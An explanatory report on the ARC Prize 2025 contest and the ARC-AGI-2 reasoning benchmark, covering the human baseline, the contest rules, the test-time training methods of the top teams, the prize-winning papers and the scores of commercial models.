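# The ARC Prize 2025 results on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark

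## The benchmark, the human baseline and the rules of the 2025 contest

ARC Prize 2025 was a public contest to build an open-source AI system that could solve ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The best entry scored 24% on the hidden puzzles. The $700,000 Grand Prize required 85%, so it went unclaimed.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, ran the contest from March 26 to November 3, 2025 on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The puzzles are based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet released in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills rather than how well it performs one particular task. The corpus tests what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without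 relying on prior knowledge or practice with that kind of problem. "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, was later added to the name, and the 2019 and 2025 versions are now called ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

Both versions of the benchmark assume a little knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the organizers' technical report on the contest, lists notions such as what counts as an object, basic topology and elementary arithmetic, which children typically have before the age of four. No task requires language or facts about the world. Each task has its own underlying logic, so nobody should be able to prepare for it.

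### The task format

A task typically contains two to five demonstration pairs. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The test-taker must infer the rule and use it to construct an output grid for each of one or more test inputs. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and every cell has one of ten colours. Computer programs receive the grids as lists of integers from 0 to 9. The test-taker must also work out the height and width of each output grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

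People and machines both get two attempts at each test input. When ARC Prize (2025) announced the benchmark, it explained that the second attempt is allowed because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and require a guess, and others may contain an ambiguity that their designers missed.

One published task, e3721c99, requires counting holes. Some coloured rectangles with holes in them act as a legend for colouring the other shapes. If the legend includes a green rectangle with two holes, every shape with two holes becomes green in the output, whatever its outline. The solver has to infer from the demonstration pairs alone that the rectangles are a key and that shapes are matched to it by their number of holes. The remaining work is counting holes and looking up colours. ARC Prize found that the AI reasoning systems of early 2025 failed to infer the key. They checked for symmetry, tried mirroring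 and other transformations, and even recognized connecting elements, but did not treat the symbols as having meaning.

### Why the organizers replaced ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 remained unbeaten for five years, but part of it was easier than the scores suggested. The best entry in the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the 100 private tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of that year's entries together solved 49%. The successful entries mostly relied on brute-force program search, which tries combinations of simple grid operations until one turns the demonstration inputs into their outputs. About half of the test could therefore be solved with raw computing power, without the abstraction it was supposed to require.

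The organizers had also used the same 100 hidden tasks in every contest from 2020 to 2024 and had given out roughly 10,000 scores on them. A single score gives a team almost no information, but a team that keeps only the changes that raise its score gradually fits its program to those 100 tasks.

ARC-AGI-1 also had a ceiling problem. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on it at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the new benchmark, adds that people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution could solve over 97% of the old tasks without much effort, which left little room to measure anything above that level.

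For the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets, the organizers removed every task that a 2020 entry had solved and wrote new ones. They used separate hidden sets for the live leaderboard and the final ranking.

| Set | Tasks | Access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Public | Teaching a system the format and the basic concepts |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Public, with answers | Researchers' own tests |
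| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | Unpublished, but exposed to providers of commercial models | Live contest leaderboard; scores of commercial models |
| Private evaluation | 120 | Unpublished | Final contest scores |

The ARC-AGI-2 training set has 1,000 tasks. That figure appears in the launch announcement, on ARC Prize's web page *ARC-AGI-2*, and in the repository that holds the files, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*. It also fits the total of 1,360 tasks on Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page, which is 1,000 plus three sets of 120. Chollet and colleagues give the training set as 400 tasks in their report on the 2025 contest. ARC-AGI-1 had exactly 400 training tasks, so that number is probably left over from the organizers' report of the year before.

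### What makes ARC-AGI-2 harder

Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks involved one transformation, such as "objects fall down". ARC-AGI-2 tasks have larger grids with more objects, and they require the solver to combine rules. In some, several rules apply at once. Task 898e7135, for example, requires the solver to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. Other tasks must be solved step by step. In cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on where the previous one went, so it is almost impossible to predict the final picture without working through the steps.

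Context can also change how a rule applies. In task b5ca7ac4, the solver stacks shapes on the left or right side of the grid, depending on a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline. Finally, some tasks, such as the hole-counting task, define their own symbols.

Scores were much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. In May 2025 the public release of OpenAI's o3 solved 53% of the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 3% of those of ARC-AGI-2. The system built by the ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 contest, fell from 56% to 2.5%, and the brute-force program that won in 2020 fell from 17% to 1.6%. On a set of 120 tasks, 3% is three or four tasks. Chollet and colleagues regard anything under 5% as noise. The record of OpenAI's smaller o3-mini supports this, since at its high setting it scored 0% in March and 3% in May.

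Scores started low partly because ARC Prize had studied where the reasoning systems of the day went wrong and written new tasks around those weaknesses. Scores near zero are good evidence that the weaknesses were real, but weaker evidence of how long they would last.

### What people score, and the dispute over "100%"

To find out whether people could solve the new tasks, the organizers tested 407 participants, most of them in San Diego, in 90-minute sessions. Each participant received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for every task solved. They made 13,405 attempts at test pairs, of which 8,277 (62%) succeeded. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with performance, which supports the organizers' view that the tasks do not reward specialist training.

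People take longer on the new tasks, but how much longer is less certain. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's successor, reports that people take an average of about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task and 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task. The original ARC-AGI-2 paper reports an average of 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds) for ARC-AGI-2. On either figure, people take at least five times as long on the new tasks as on the old ones.

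The 62% covers all the candidate tasks, including those the organizers later rejected. They kept a candidate only if at least two participants solved one or more of its test pairs within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each candidate, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper. The organizers then divided the remaining tasks among the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets.

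At least two people thus solved every evaluation task, which is why ARC Prize's leaderboard gives humans a score of 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this misleading. Using a chart in the benchmark paper, the post estimates that about 4.8 people on average solved each semi-private task. If nine people tried each task, the average participant solved 53% of the tasks they tried; if ten did, the figure is 48%. Commercial systems had passed that level by the end of 2025.

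The 100% and 53% figures can both be correct because they measure different things. If ten people attempt the same ten tasks and exactly two of them solve each task, the group scores 100% by the leaderboard's method, while the average person scores 20%. The 100% figure shows that every task could be solved by someone. The 53% figure estimates what one participant would score, so it is the fairer comparison for one AI system.

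Other studies show the same gap. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of ARC-AGI-1 by Solim LeGris and colleagues, people recruited online averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks, although 790 of the 800 public tasks had at least one solver. *ARCANA* (2026), a newer benchmark of analogical reasoning, reports both measures. Its average participant scored 69%, while 96% of its tasks had at least two solvers. The ARC Prize leaderboard is confusing because its human score for ARC-AGI-1, 98%, came from one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. Next to that score, the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 makes the newer version look slightly easier for people.

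The 53% is also uncertain. The count of nine or ten people per task is an average over all the candidate tasks, and if only eight people had tried the typical semi-private task, the result would be 60%. ARC Prize itself gave 60% as the human average at the launch, listed beneath the 100%, and its repository gives 66% for the public evaluation tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, the first version of the forum post, used the private set, with about 4.3 solvers per task, and got 48%. The organizers had matched the two sets to within one point, so the five-point difference suggests that the method is rough. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of between a half and two-thirds.

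People might also do better under other conditions. Participants had a fixed time and earned money per solution, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard task and moving on. However, the filter let through some tasks that few people can solve. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is still about a one-in-four chance that at least two of nine participants will solve it. When a task has more than one defensible answer, even an ideal solver needs some luck. The forum post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 semi-private tasks. The Grand Prize threshold of 85% was well above the average participant's score.

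### Prizes and limits

The contest offered $1,000,000 in prizes. The Grand Prize was $700,000, to be shared by up to five teams that reached 85% on the private evaluation set within the computing limits. If no team did, the money would carry over to later contests. Another $125,000 was guaranteed for 2025, with $50,000 for the five highest scores, half of it to the winner, and $75,000 for the three best papers, including $50,000 for first place. The remaining $175,000 was reserved for prizes to be announced later. ARC Prize's launch announcement swaps the totals for scores and papers, but its contest page and the benchmark paper both give the split above. Judges marked papers on six equally weighted criteria, only one of which was accuracy, so a paper with a new idea could win despite modest accuracy.

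Each entry had at most 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors (GPUs) to attempt the 240 tasks in the semi-private and private sets, or 12 GPU-minutes per task. ARC Prize valued the computing at about $50 per entry, or some 21 cents per task, roughly a thousandth of what the cheaper run of the o3 preview had cost. The contest page also mentions an efficiency of about $2.50 per task as a condition of the Grand Prize, but the hardware limit was much stricter.

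Entries had no internet access. This kept the hidden tasks from leaking and ruled out commercial models such as GPT or Claude, which run on their providers' servers. Teams could use only models they could load onto the contest machine.

To win money, a team had to release its own code and methods under a permissive public-domain licence, and any outside code it used had to carry a licence that allows public sharing. In 2024 the team MindsAI scored highest on ARC-AGI-1, with 55.5%, but gave up its claim to a prize by keeping its solution private. For 2025 the organizers began requiring teams to publish their solutions before learning their scores on the private set.

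Commercial models appear on a separate leaderboard, which offers no contest prizes and does not apply the contest's computing limits or its ban on internet access. They attempt the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize reports the cost per task beside each score because, it argues, a search with unlimited resources would eventually solve any of these puzzles. The leaderboard lists the human panel's cost as $17 per task, most of it attendance fees, though ARC Prize thinks people could do the work for $2 to $5.

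## The contest of March to November 2025 and how the top entries worked

The contest drew 1,455 teams, who made 15,154 entries. The 2024 contest had attracted almost as many teams (1,430) and somewhat more entries (17,789). ARC Prize gave these final scores for the five prize-winning teams:

| Place | Team | Final score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% | $25,000 |
| 2 | the ARChitects | 16.53% | $10,000 |
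| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% | $5,000 |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% | $5,000 |
| 5 | G. Barbadillo | 6.53% | $5,000 |

A system's score is the share of test inputs it answers correctly in each task, averaged over all tasks. NVARC's 24.03% is therefore equivalent to solving about 29 of the 120 tasks, and the gap between fourth and fifth place was less than 0.2 of a task.

The top three teams all relied on test-time training, in which a system adjusts its model's weights on a task's demonstration pairs just before answering. Chollet and colleagues first saw the technique used on ARC in 2023 by Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI. The ARChitects' winning 2024 system also used it, and several of the 2025 entries built on that system.

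### Test-time training, step by step

Long before the contest run, a team trains an existing language model on a large number of ARC-like tasks. The contest's computing limits do not cover this stage. The model reads and writes tokens, normally pieces of words, so the team first turns each grid into a string of tokens. NVARC cut its model's vocabulary to 16 tokens, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), a later study that builds on NVARC's model. That is enough for the ten colours and a few markers.

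During the run, each unfamiliar task comes with perhaps three demonstration pairs, too few to train on, so the system creates more by transforming them. Rotations and reflections give each grid eight orientations, and there are more than 3.6 million ways to permute ten colours. The system applies the same change to every grid in the task so that they still share a rule, although "objects fall down" may become "objects fall left". It then hides the output of one pair and trains the model to produce it from the other pairs. This process uses only information that a human test-taker would also see.

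This training has to be quick. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Suppose one layer's weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096. Training then adjusts only A and B, which together have about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The shared dimension, here 32, is called the rank. The ARChitects used rank 32 in their final entry and trained for 128 steps per task, with a different random variant of the task at each step. NVARC used rank 256.

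Next, the system generates candidate answers. The ARChitects' 2024 system explores many continuations, because one early mistake would spoil the grid if it took only the most probable token at each step. It abandons any continuation whose total probability falls below a cutoff. According to the team's account of its 2025 work, published by the cloud-computing company Lambda, which sponsored the team's hardware, they extended this search by having the program guess the next 16 to 32 tokens at once and check them together. This made the search 4.7 times faster and let them lower the cutoff from 17% to 7%. Because the probabilities of all complete answers cannot add up to more than 100%, a single search can return at most five candidates with the old cutoff and 14 with the new one.

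Finally, the system chooses which two candidates to submit. It rotates and recolours each candidate along with the task, uses the model to calculate the candidate's probability in each of these views, and multiplies the results. For example, if one candidate gets 60%, 60% and 1% in three views and another gets 30% in all three, the products are 0.0036 and 0.027, so the second ranks higher. Wrong answers that look right in one view therefore tend to rank low. The ARChitects used eight views in 2024 and 32 in 2025.

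Barbadillo (2025) reports in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* that training on each task raised his score in the 2024 contest from 11% to 33%. In April 2025 he adapted the ARChitects' published system to the new hardware and trained it on each task separately rather than on groups of tasks. With little more than these changes and some tuning, he became the first entrant to pass 10% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects also switched to training on one task at a time.

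### NVARC: puzzles made in advance

NVARC consisted of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA. Their paper, *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025*, lists three components of their solution: a pipeline for making synthetic puzzles, an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 system, and an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that repeatedly revises its own answer.

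The puzzles were the team's main departure from the 2024 system. Long chains of reasoning would not fit into the contest's 12 hours, so the team did the compute-intensive reasoning beforehand, as NVIDIA explains in its post about the win. It used a series of increasingly strong open-weight language models (models that anyone can download) to generate puzzles in stages. In part of this process, it broke puzzles down into the concepts behind them, then mixed those concepts to produce new puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of work on the benchmark by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), reports that this mixing produced 266,000 puzzles, of which about 103,000 were valid.

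Together with existing puzzle collections, this gave NVARC 104,539 puzzles. The team rotated, recoloured and otherwise varied them to produce about 3.2 million training examples. It trained a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Qwen3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the contest, the team applied test-time training to this model on each task, much as described above.

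The recursive component probably contributed little to the score. NVIDIA originally reported that NVARC scored 27.64% on the live leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh later ran the released Qwen3 model on the same semi-private tasks, and it averaged 28.96%. The released model may differ from the one in the winning entry, but the result suggests that the language model could reach the winning score without the recursive component.

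The effect of NVARC's synthetic puzzles is harder to separate from that of its newer base model, because NVARC changed both the data and the model. Three teams entered versions of the ARChitects' 2024 design in the 2025 contest. On the live leaderboard, Barbadillo's light adaptation scored 11.94%, the ARChitects' improved version 16.94%, and NVARC's version 27.64%. Model size does not explain NVARC's lead, since the ARChitects used a model with 8 billion parameters, twice the size of NVARC's.

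Other teams' experience suggests that a large supply of puzzles is not enough. Barbadillo wrote 32 programs that could generate unlimited tasks, but the models he trained on them solved no real ARC tasks, which he blamed on a lack of variety. The ARChitects tried to build puzzles out of imitation Atari game screens, but found only one in 50 to 100 novel and interesting enough to keep. A partly hand-picked set of 150 did not improve their results enough to justify continuing.

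Nguyen and Trinh tried adding to NVARC's training. They generated 95,993 tasks from 12,000 formally defined rules and checked that the demonstrations in each task ruled out a set of similar rules. Further training on 1,920 records of real tasks raised the model's average from 28.96% to 31.72%, but adding the synthetic tasks did not improve it further. These tasks differed from the real ones in some obvious ways. For example, the output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. NVARC's puzzles may have helped because they were closer to the tasks that people write, though neither experiment tests this directly.

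### The ARChitects: revising the whole grid

The ARChitects spent the first half of the contest improving their 2024 system, which briefly led the leaderboard in July and reached 16.94% on August 11. By then they had concluded that its design was limiting their progress. The model was autoregressive, so it wrote a grid one token at a time and could not change a cell once written. It had trouble with diagonal lines, with puzzles that require trying several arrangements, and with tasks that simulate a process.

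They replaced it with LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model. During training, the program hides a random share of the cells in an output grid, and the model learns to predict them from everything still visible, including cells to the right and below. To produce an answer, the model starts with every cell hidden and fills in the grid over several rounds.

The ARChitects also changed how the model represents position. Language models normally number tokens in a single sequence, so two vertically adjacent cells may be 30 places apart. The team gave each cell a two-dimensional position and used an encoding that covers diagonal and other directions as well as rows and columns. Training on ARC-like tasks took 39 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

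Their most useful discovery came five days before the deadline. In the standard procedure, the model commits to a colour for some cells and hides the rest again before the next round. But the model represents each token as a list of numbers, so tokens can be blended, for example one quarter red and three quarters blue. The team fed the model's uncertain predictions back as blends and added the token for "hidden" to every cell. The model then revised the entire grid on each pass. According to the team, this happened because the model had learned to treat the "hidden" token as a sign that a cell needed improvement.

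The final system made 102 such passes per task, in two rounds of 51 with a fresh start in between. Each pass used a different rotated or recoloured version of the task. On hard tasks the system often switched back and forth between answers, so the team submitted the two grids that came up most frequently.

This model had to know the size of the output grid in advance, and a second model supplied it. In Lambda's published account, the main model solved about 30.5% of the public evaluation tasks when given the correct size, and the second model got the size right about 85% of the time, for an expected score of 26%. The best live score was lower, at 21.67%, and the team suspected they had tuned the system too closely to the public tasks. The new design still scored almost five points higher than the old one on the same leaderboard. It might have improved further with more time, because the team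 never trained the model on its own blended predictions and used the diffusion approach in only 17 of their 60 submissions.

### MindsAI and Giotto.ai

MindsAI's third-place system was a heavily engineered version of test-time training. ARC Prize lists its main components as fine-tuning on each task, combining answers from many altered versions of the task, new pretraining techniques, and tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how the input is divided into tokens.

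Giotto.ai, a Swiss company, led the live leaderboard at one point but does not appear in the final ranking. An undated snapshot of ARC Prize's leaderboard shows it in first place with 27.08%, ten points ahead of the ARChitects. The snapshot dates from August 11 or later, since it includes the ARChitects' score from that day, and NVARC was not yet in the top five. When ARC Prize (2025) announced the winners in December, it did not mention Giotto.ai.

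*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless almost certainly gives a public description of the company's system. It describes an entry that scored exactly 27.08% on the semi-private set, and Giotto.ai's chief technology officer, Matteo Caorsi, is a co-author. The summary of his talk about the company's entry, *ARC-AGI a secret sauce for reasoning LLMs?*, lists the same methods.

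That system used only 200 million parameters, a twentieth of NVARC's, and trained on more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks. At test time it adapted to each task, generated about 180 candidates and ranked them across different views, a method that the team took largely from the ARChitects. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues also recorded how their score changed along the way:

| Change | Live score afterwards |
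|---|---|
| First entry, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | 3.75% |
| Better settings | 5.00% |
| Switch to LongT5, a model built for long inputs | 7.08% |
| Running on all the hidden tasks, after finding that the program had processed only half | 12.08% |
| Grokking: continuing to train long after the model fits its training data | 19.86% |
| Showing each grid in two reading orders | 25.00% |
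| Also training the model to repair corrupted tasks | 27.08% |

The largest gain, nearly eight points, came from longer training before the contest run. The order of the changes affects how much each seems to add, but both this team and NVARC got much of their improvement from preparation that the 12-hour limit does not cover.

### Barbadillo's alternative

Barbadillo spent most of the contest on a different idea, which was to have a model write Python programs and learn from the ones that failed. A program can be run on the demonstration inputs and rejected if it produces the wrong outputs, whereas a grid that a model outputs directly can't be checked this way.

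His method is called hindsight relabelling. Suppose the model writes a program to turn grid A into grid B, but running it produces grid C. The program fails the original task, but it correctly solves the task of turning A into C. The system trains the model on that new task and lets it try again. In a test with simple drawings, a model trained on pictures of at most five elements learned this way to reproduce pictures with more than 100.

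The gain was smaller on real puzzles. With a budget of 512 programs per task, the method raised the share of ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks solved from 23.3% to 28.3%. It solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The starting model, an existing program-writing model trained on ARC-like puzzles, could solve only 0.8% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. Barbadillo concluded that he needed a stronger model and a better search, but he still expected the approach to win eventually. His result reflects the weakness of that model more than the quality of the method, because the system had little to learn from when almost every attempt was far from a solution. He won his prize with his April adaptation of the ARChitects' 2024 system.

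### Why final scores were lower than live scores

All four prize-winning teams with a known live score did worse on the private tasks than on the semi-private tasks of the live leaderboard.

| Team | Highest known live score | Final score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | 3.6 |
| the ARChitects | 21.67% | 16.53% | 5.1 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | 2.8 |
| G. Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | 5.4 |

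Some of the drop is expected when teams pick the best of many runs. Nguyen and Trinh found that repeated runs of an identical NVARC-type system varied with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. If a team runs such a system ten times, its best live score will on average be about three points above the system's true average. The private score is not inflated in this way, because the team cannot see it when choosing a run.

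The private tasks may also have been harder for these systems. The organizers matched the two sets by human accuracy, but the sets may still differ in difficulty for machines. With only 120 tasks in each set, a gap of five points could easily arise by chance. The four drops are not independent evidence, since all four teams used related methods on the same tasks. NVARC's 0.56-point lead over Giotto.ai at the top of the live leaderboard is similarly uncertain, as it is well within the variation between two runs of one system.

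## The winning papers and the scores of commercial AI systems

Researchers submitted 90 papers for the contest's paper prizes, up from 47 in 2024. The $50,000 first prize went to a paper on a network that solves about 8% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, a third of NVARC's score. NVARC's paper received an honourable mention. ARC Prize added five runner-up prizes of $2,500 each because it thought the submissions were good enough to deserve them.

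### The refinement loop

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". A refinement loop repeatedly improves a candidate solution to one task using a feedback signal. On an ARC task, a system proposes a rule, applies it to the demonstration inputs, compares the results with the demonstration outputs, revises the rule and tries again. Software can check the results because the demonstration pairs include the right answers. An incorrect rule can still pass this check. If the largest object happens to be on the left in all three demonstrations, "recolour the largest object" and "recolour the leftmost object" both pass.

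The ARC Prize technical report uses the term "refinement loop" broadly. The system may revise a Python program, instructions in English, a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) or, as in test-time training, the weights of a neural network. By this definition, almost every strong system of 2025 had a refinement loop, so having one does not by itself explain why some did better than others.

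### The Tiny Recursive Model

The winning paper describes a network with 7 million parameters, compared with 4 billion in NVARC's language model. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, calls it the Tiny Recursive Model. It works with the puzzle x, a current answer y and a hidden state z, which is a block of numbers that serves as scratch paper. A single network with two layers performs both of these updates:

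- z ← net(x, y, z), six times in a row
- y ← net(y, z), once

The first update revises the scratch work using the puzzle and the current answer. The second rewrites the answer using the scratch work. Each improvement step repeats this cycle three times, with seven passes through the network per cycle, and the model takes 16 steps when tested. That makes 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 passes. Since the network has two layers, this amounts to 672 layers of computation.

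In training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every improvement step, so the network learns to improve a flawed draft. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the design on very hard Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 87.4% of them. Merging the answer and the scratch work into one state lowered the score to 71.9%. Using four layers with fewer repetitions lowered it from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because a larger network overfits on so little training data, though Jolicoeur-Martineau has no theory to support this. Results on Sudoku may not carry over to ARC. The version that did best on Sudoku solved 29.6% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, while a version with a different way of combining information across the grid solved 44.6%.

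The Tiny Recursive Model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, both on the public evaluation sets. For each task, it attempts up to 1,000 rotated, recoloured or shifted variants and submits the most common answers. Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two networks with 27 million parameters in total and scored 40.3% and 5.0%. The improvement on ARC-AGI-2 is three or four tasks out of 120.

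### CompressARC

CompressARC, which won the $5,000 third prize, has only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, start from the principle that the shortest full description of data is likely to capture its underlying pattern. One such description would be a program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing output grid, which can contain anything. The program will be much shorter if it encodes the rule once and reuses it for each pair than if it lists every cell separately, and the shorter version will probably fill in the missing grid by the same rule.

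Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Liao and Gu use a small neural network that turns random numbers into grids. Training then minimizes the sum of two quantities, which together approximate the length of the description:

- the information stored in the network's input, measured by how far its learned distribution departs from plain random noise (the Kullback–Leibler divergence)
- the information needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids (the cross-entropy)

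If the network gives a cell's true colour a probability of p, correcting that cell takes −log₂ p bits. Correcting a 10 by 10 grid takes 332 bits if the network guesses evenly among ten colours, but only about 1.5 bits if it gives every true colour a probability of 99%. The missing grid adds no correction bits because any filling is allowed, and the network's prediction for it becomes the answer.

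In one puzzle, 272f95fa, light-blue lines divide the grid into nine boxes. The corner boxes must stay black, the middle one becomes magenta, and each of the other four takes a colour that depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps the network reproduced the light-blue lines. After 200 it produced blocks of colour bounded by the lines, and after 350 the blocks had the right colours for their directions, though the centre was still wrong. By the end, only four of the 18 parts of the network's input still held information. They encoded the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

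CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and 34.75% of its training tasks, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize combines the two figures into a score of "20–34%". The 20% is the fairer measure, because Liao and Gu consulted the training tasks when designing the network's layers. ARC Prize also credits the system with 4% on ARC-AGI-2, but does not name the evaluation set.

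Much of the system's ability comes from this design work. The network treats a rotated, reflected or recoloured puzzle as equivalent to the original and has built-in operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. A conventional image network that Liao and Gu trained on one puzzle at a time solved only 0.75% of the same evaluation tasks.

### How far "zero-pretraining" is accurate

ARC Prize describes both CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model as "zero-pretraining" methods, which, according to its technical report, start with an untrained network for a specific task and fit it using only examples of that task. CompressARC fits this description, but the Tiny Recursive Model is a single network trained on 1,280 tasks together: the 1,000 training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the demonstration pairs of the 120 public evaluation tasks.

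This training took far too long for the contest. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) puts it at roughly 48 hours on four H100 processors, each about eight times as fast as the contest's L4s. The contest allowed about 1/32 of that computing. McGovern therefore trained the model in advance, following the original recipe closely, and it reached 10% on the public evaluation set. During the contest run, he trained it further on the demonstration pairs of the hidden tasks, and it scored 6.67% on the semi-private set, equivalent to eight tasks.

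McGovern calls the first stage, 48 hours of training on other puzzles, pre-training. He also tried a way of adapting the network to new tasks that takes less computation. The network receives a learned code for each task, and he trained only the codes for the new tasks, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This scored close to zero in a trial on public tasks. The network evidently had not learned general methods that it could apply to a new task when only the code changed.

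Results for the older Hierarchical Reasoning Model give a rough idea of how much training on the other puzzles helps. According to a comparison in Liao and Gu's paper, the model scored 40.3% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 after training on both the training and evaluation puzzles, but 31% when ARC Prize left out the training puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model is "zero-pretraining" only in the sense that it learns nothing from text or other outside data.

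### SOAR and the meaning of its 52%

The $20,000 second prize went to SOAR, a system in which a language model writes Python programs and then learns from its own attempts. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025), the model writes 3,000 programs for each task. The system then makes 3,000 revisions, each time giving the model an earlier program with its correct and incorrect outputs. It favours programs that already do well but also tries some that it has explored less. Finally, it counts each program's output grid as a vote, giving more weight to programs that solve more demonstration pairs.

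The learning stage uses hindsight relabelling, which treats a program that fails its own task as a correct solution to a different one. Barbadillo also used this technique in his contest work. Pourcel and colleagues trained the model on a selection of the relabelled programs and on examples of successful repairs. They repeated the cycle of search and training four times on the public training tasks, then twice on the evaluation tasks without using the answers.

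Pourcel and colleagues' smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 1% of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with a single program per task. Search raised this to 14.25%, and search with learning raised it to 36.25%. The best single model reached 45.5%. They solved 52% by pooling the programs of all five models they had trained and taking a combined vote.

SOAR's 52% is a score. ARC Prize's December post correctly says that SOAR raised performance "up to 52%", but the technical report of January 2026 says "by up to 52%", which would make it a gain. The paper reports no gain of that size. Learning added between 19 and 23 percentage points to each model's result with search alone.

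The score also required a lot of computing, with 30,000 programs per task across the five models. At least one program produced the right output in 57.25% of the tasks, so the vote missed a correct answer in about 5% of them. All these results are for the easier ARC-AGI-1.

### Searches built on Grok-4

Two of the runners-up ran refinement loops around Grok-4, a commercial model from xAI, without changing its weights. Berman's earlier system used Python programs, but he found the rules of ARC-AGI-2 too complicated to express neatly in code. His new system, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, has Grok-4 write 30 sets of instructions in plain English. Other copies of the model apply them to the demonstration inputs, and the system scores the results, with partial credit for correct cells. If none is perfect, it revises the best five individually, then combines the best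 five into new versions, for at most 40 candidates per task. The drawback of English is that a model may misapply an instruction, whereas a program always runs the same way.

In his code repository, *arc_agi*, Pang describes a search that still writes programs in Python and reuses ideas between tasks. He first ran the system on the 1,000 training tasks, which gave it a library of 538 programs. For each new task, the system picks two programs from the library, favouring those that come closest to solving the demonstration pairs, and includes them in the prompt. It then adds the best new program to the library. The system calls the model only ten times per task.

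Berman reports a score of 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and Pang reports 26.0% on its semi-private set, compared with 16.0% for Grok-4 alone. Pang's system cost $3.97 per task, according to a results table reproduced by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. On ARC-AGI-1, Berman's system scored 79.6% at $8.42 per task, and Pang's scored 77.1% at less than a third of the cost ($2.56).

### Commercial models and Poetiq's harness

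By December 2025, newer commercial models could beat both of these systems without an added search. On the semi-private set, ARC Prize verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task, and 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $0.81 per task. The highest verified score was 54%, at about $31 per task, from an open-source harness that the start-up Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro.

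A harness is software that runs a refinement loop from outside the model, without changing Gemini's weights. It requests a candidate solution, checks it, and adds the result to the next prompt. Repetition helps even without useful feedback. If a model finds the right rule in one attempt out of five, five independent attempts would include a correct one 67% of the time, and the demonstration pairs would help the harness identify it. In practice the benefit is smaller, because a model that misreads a puzzle once is likely to misread it again.

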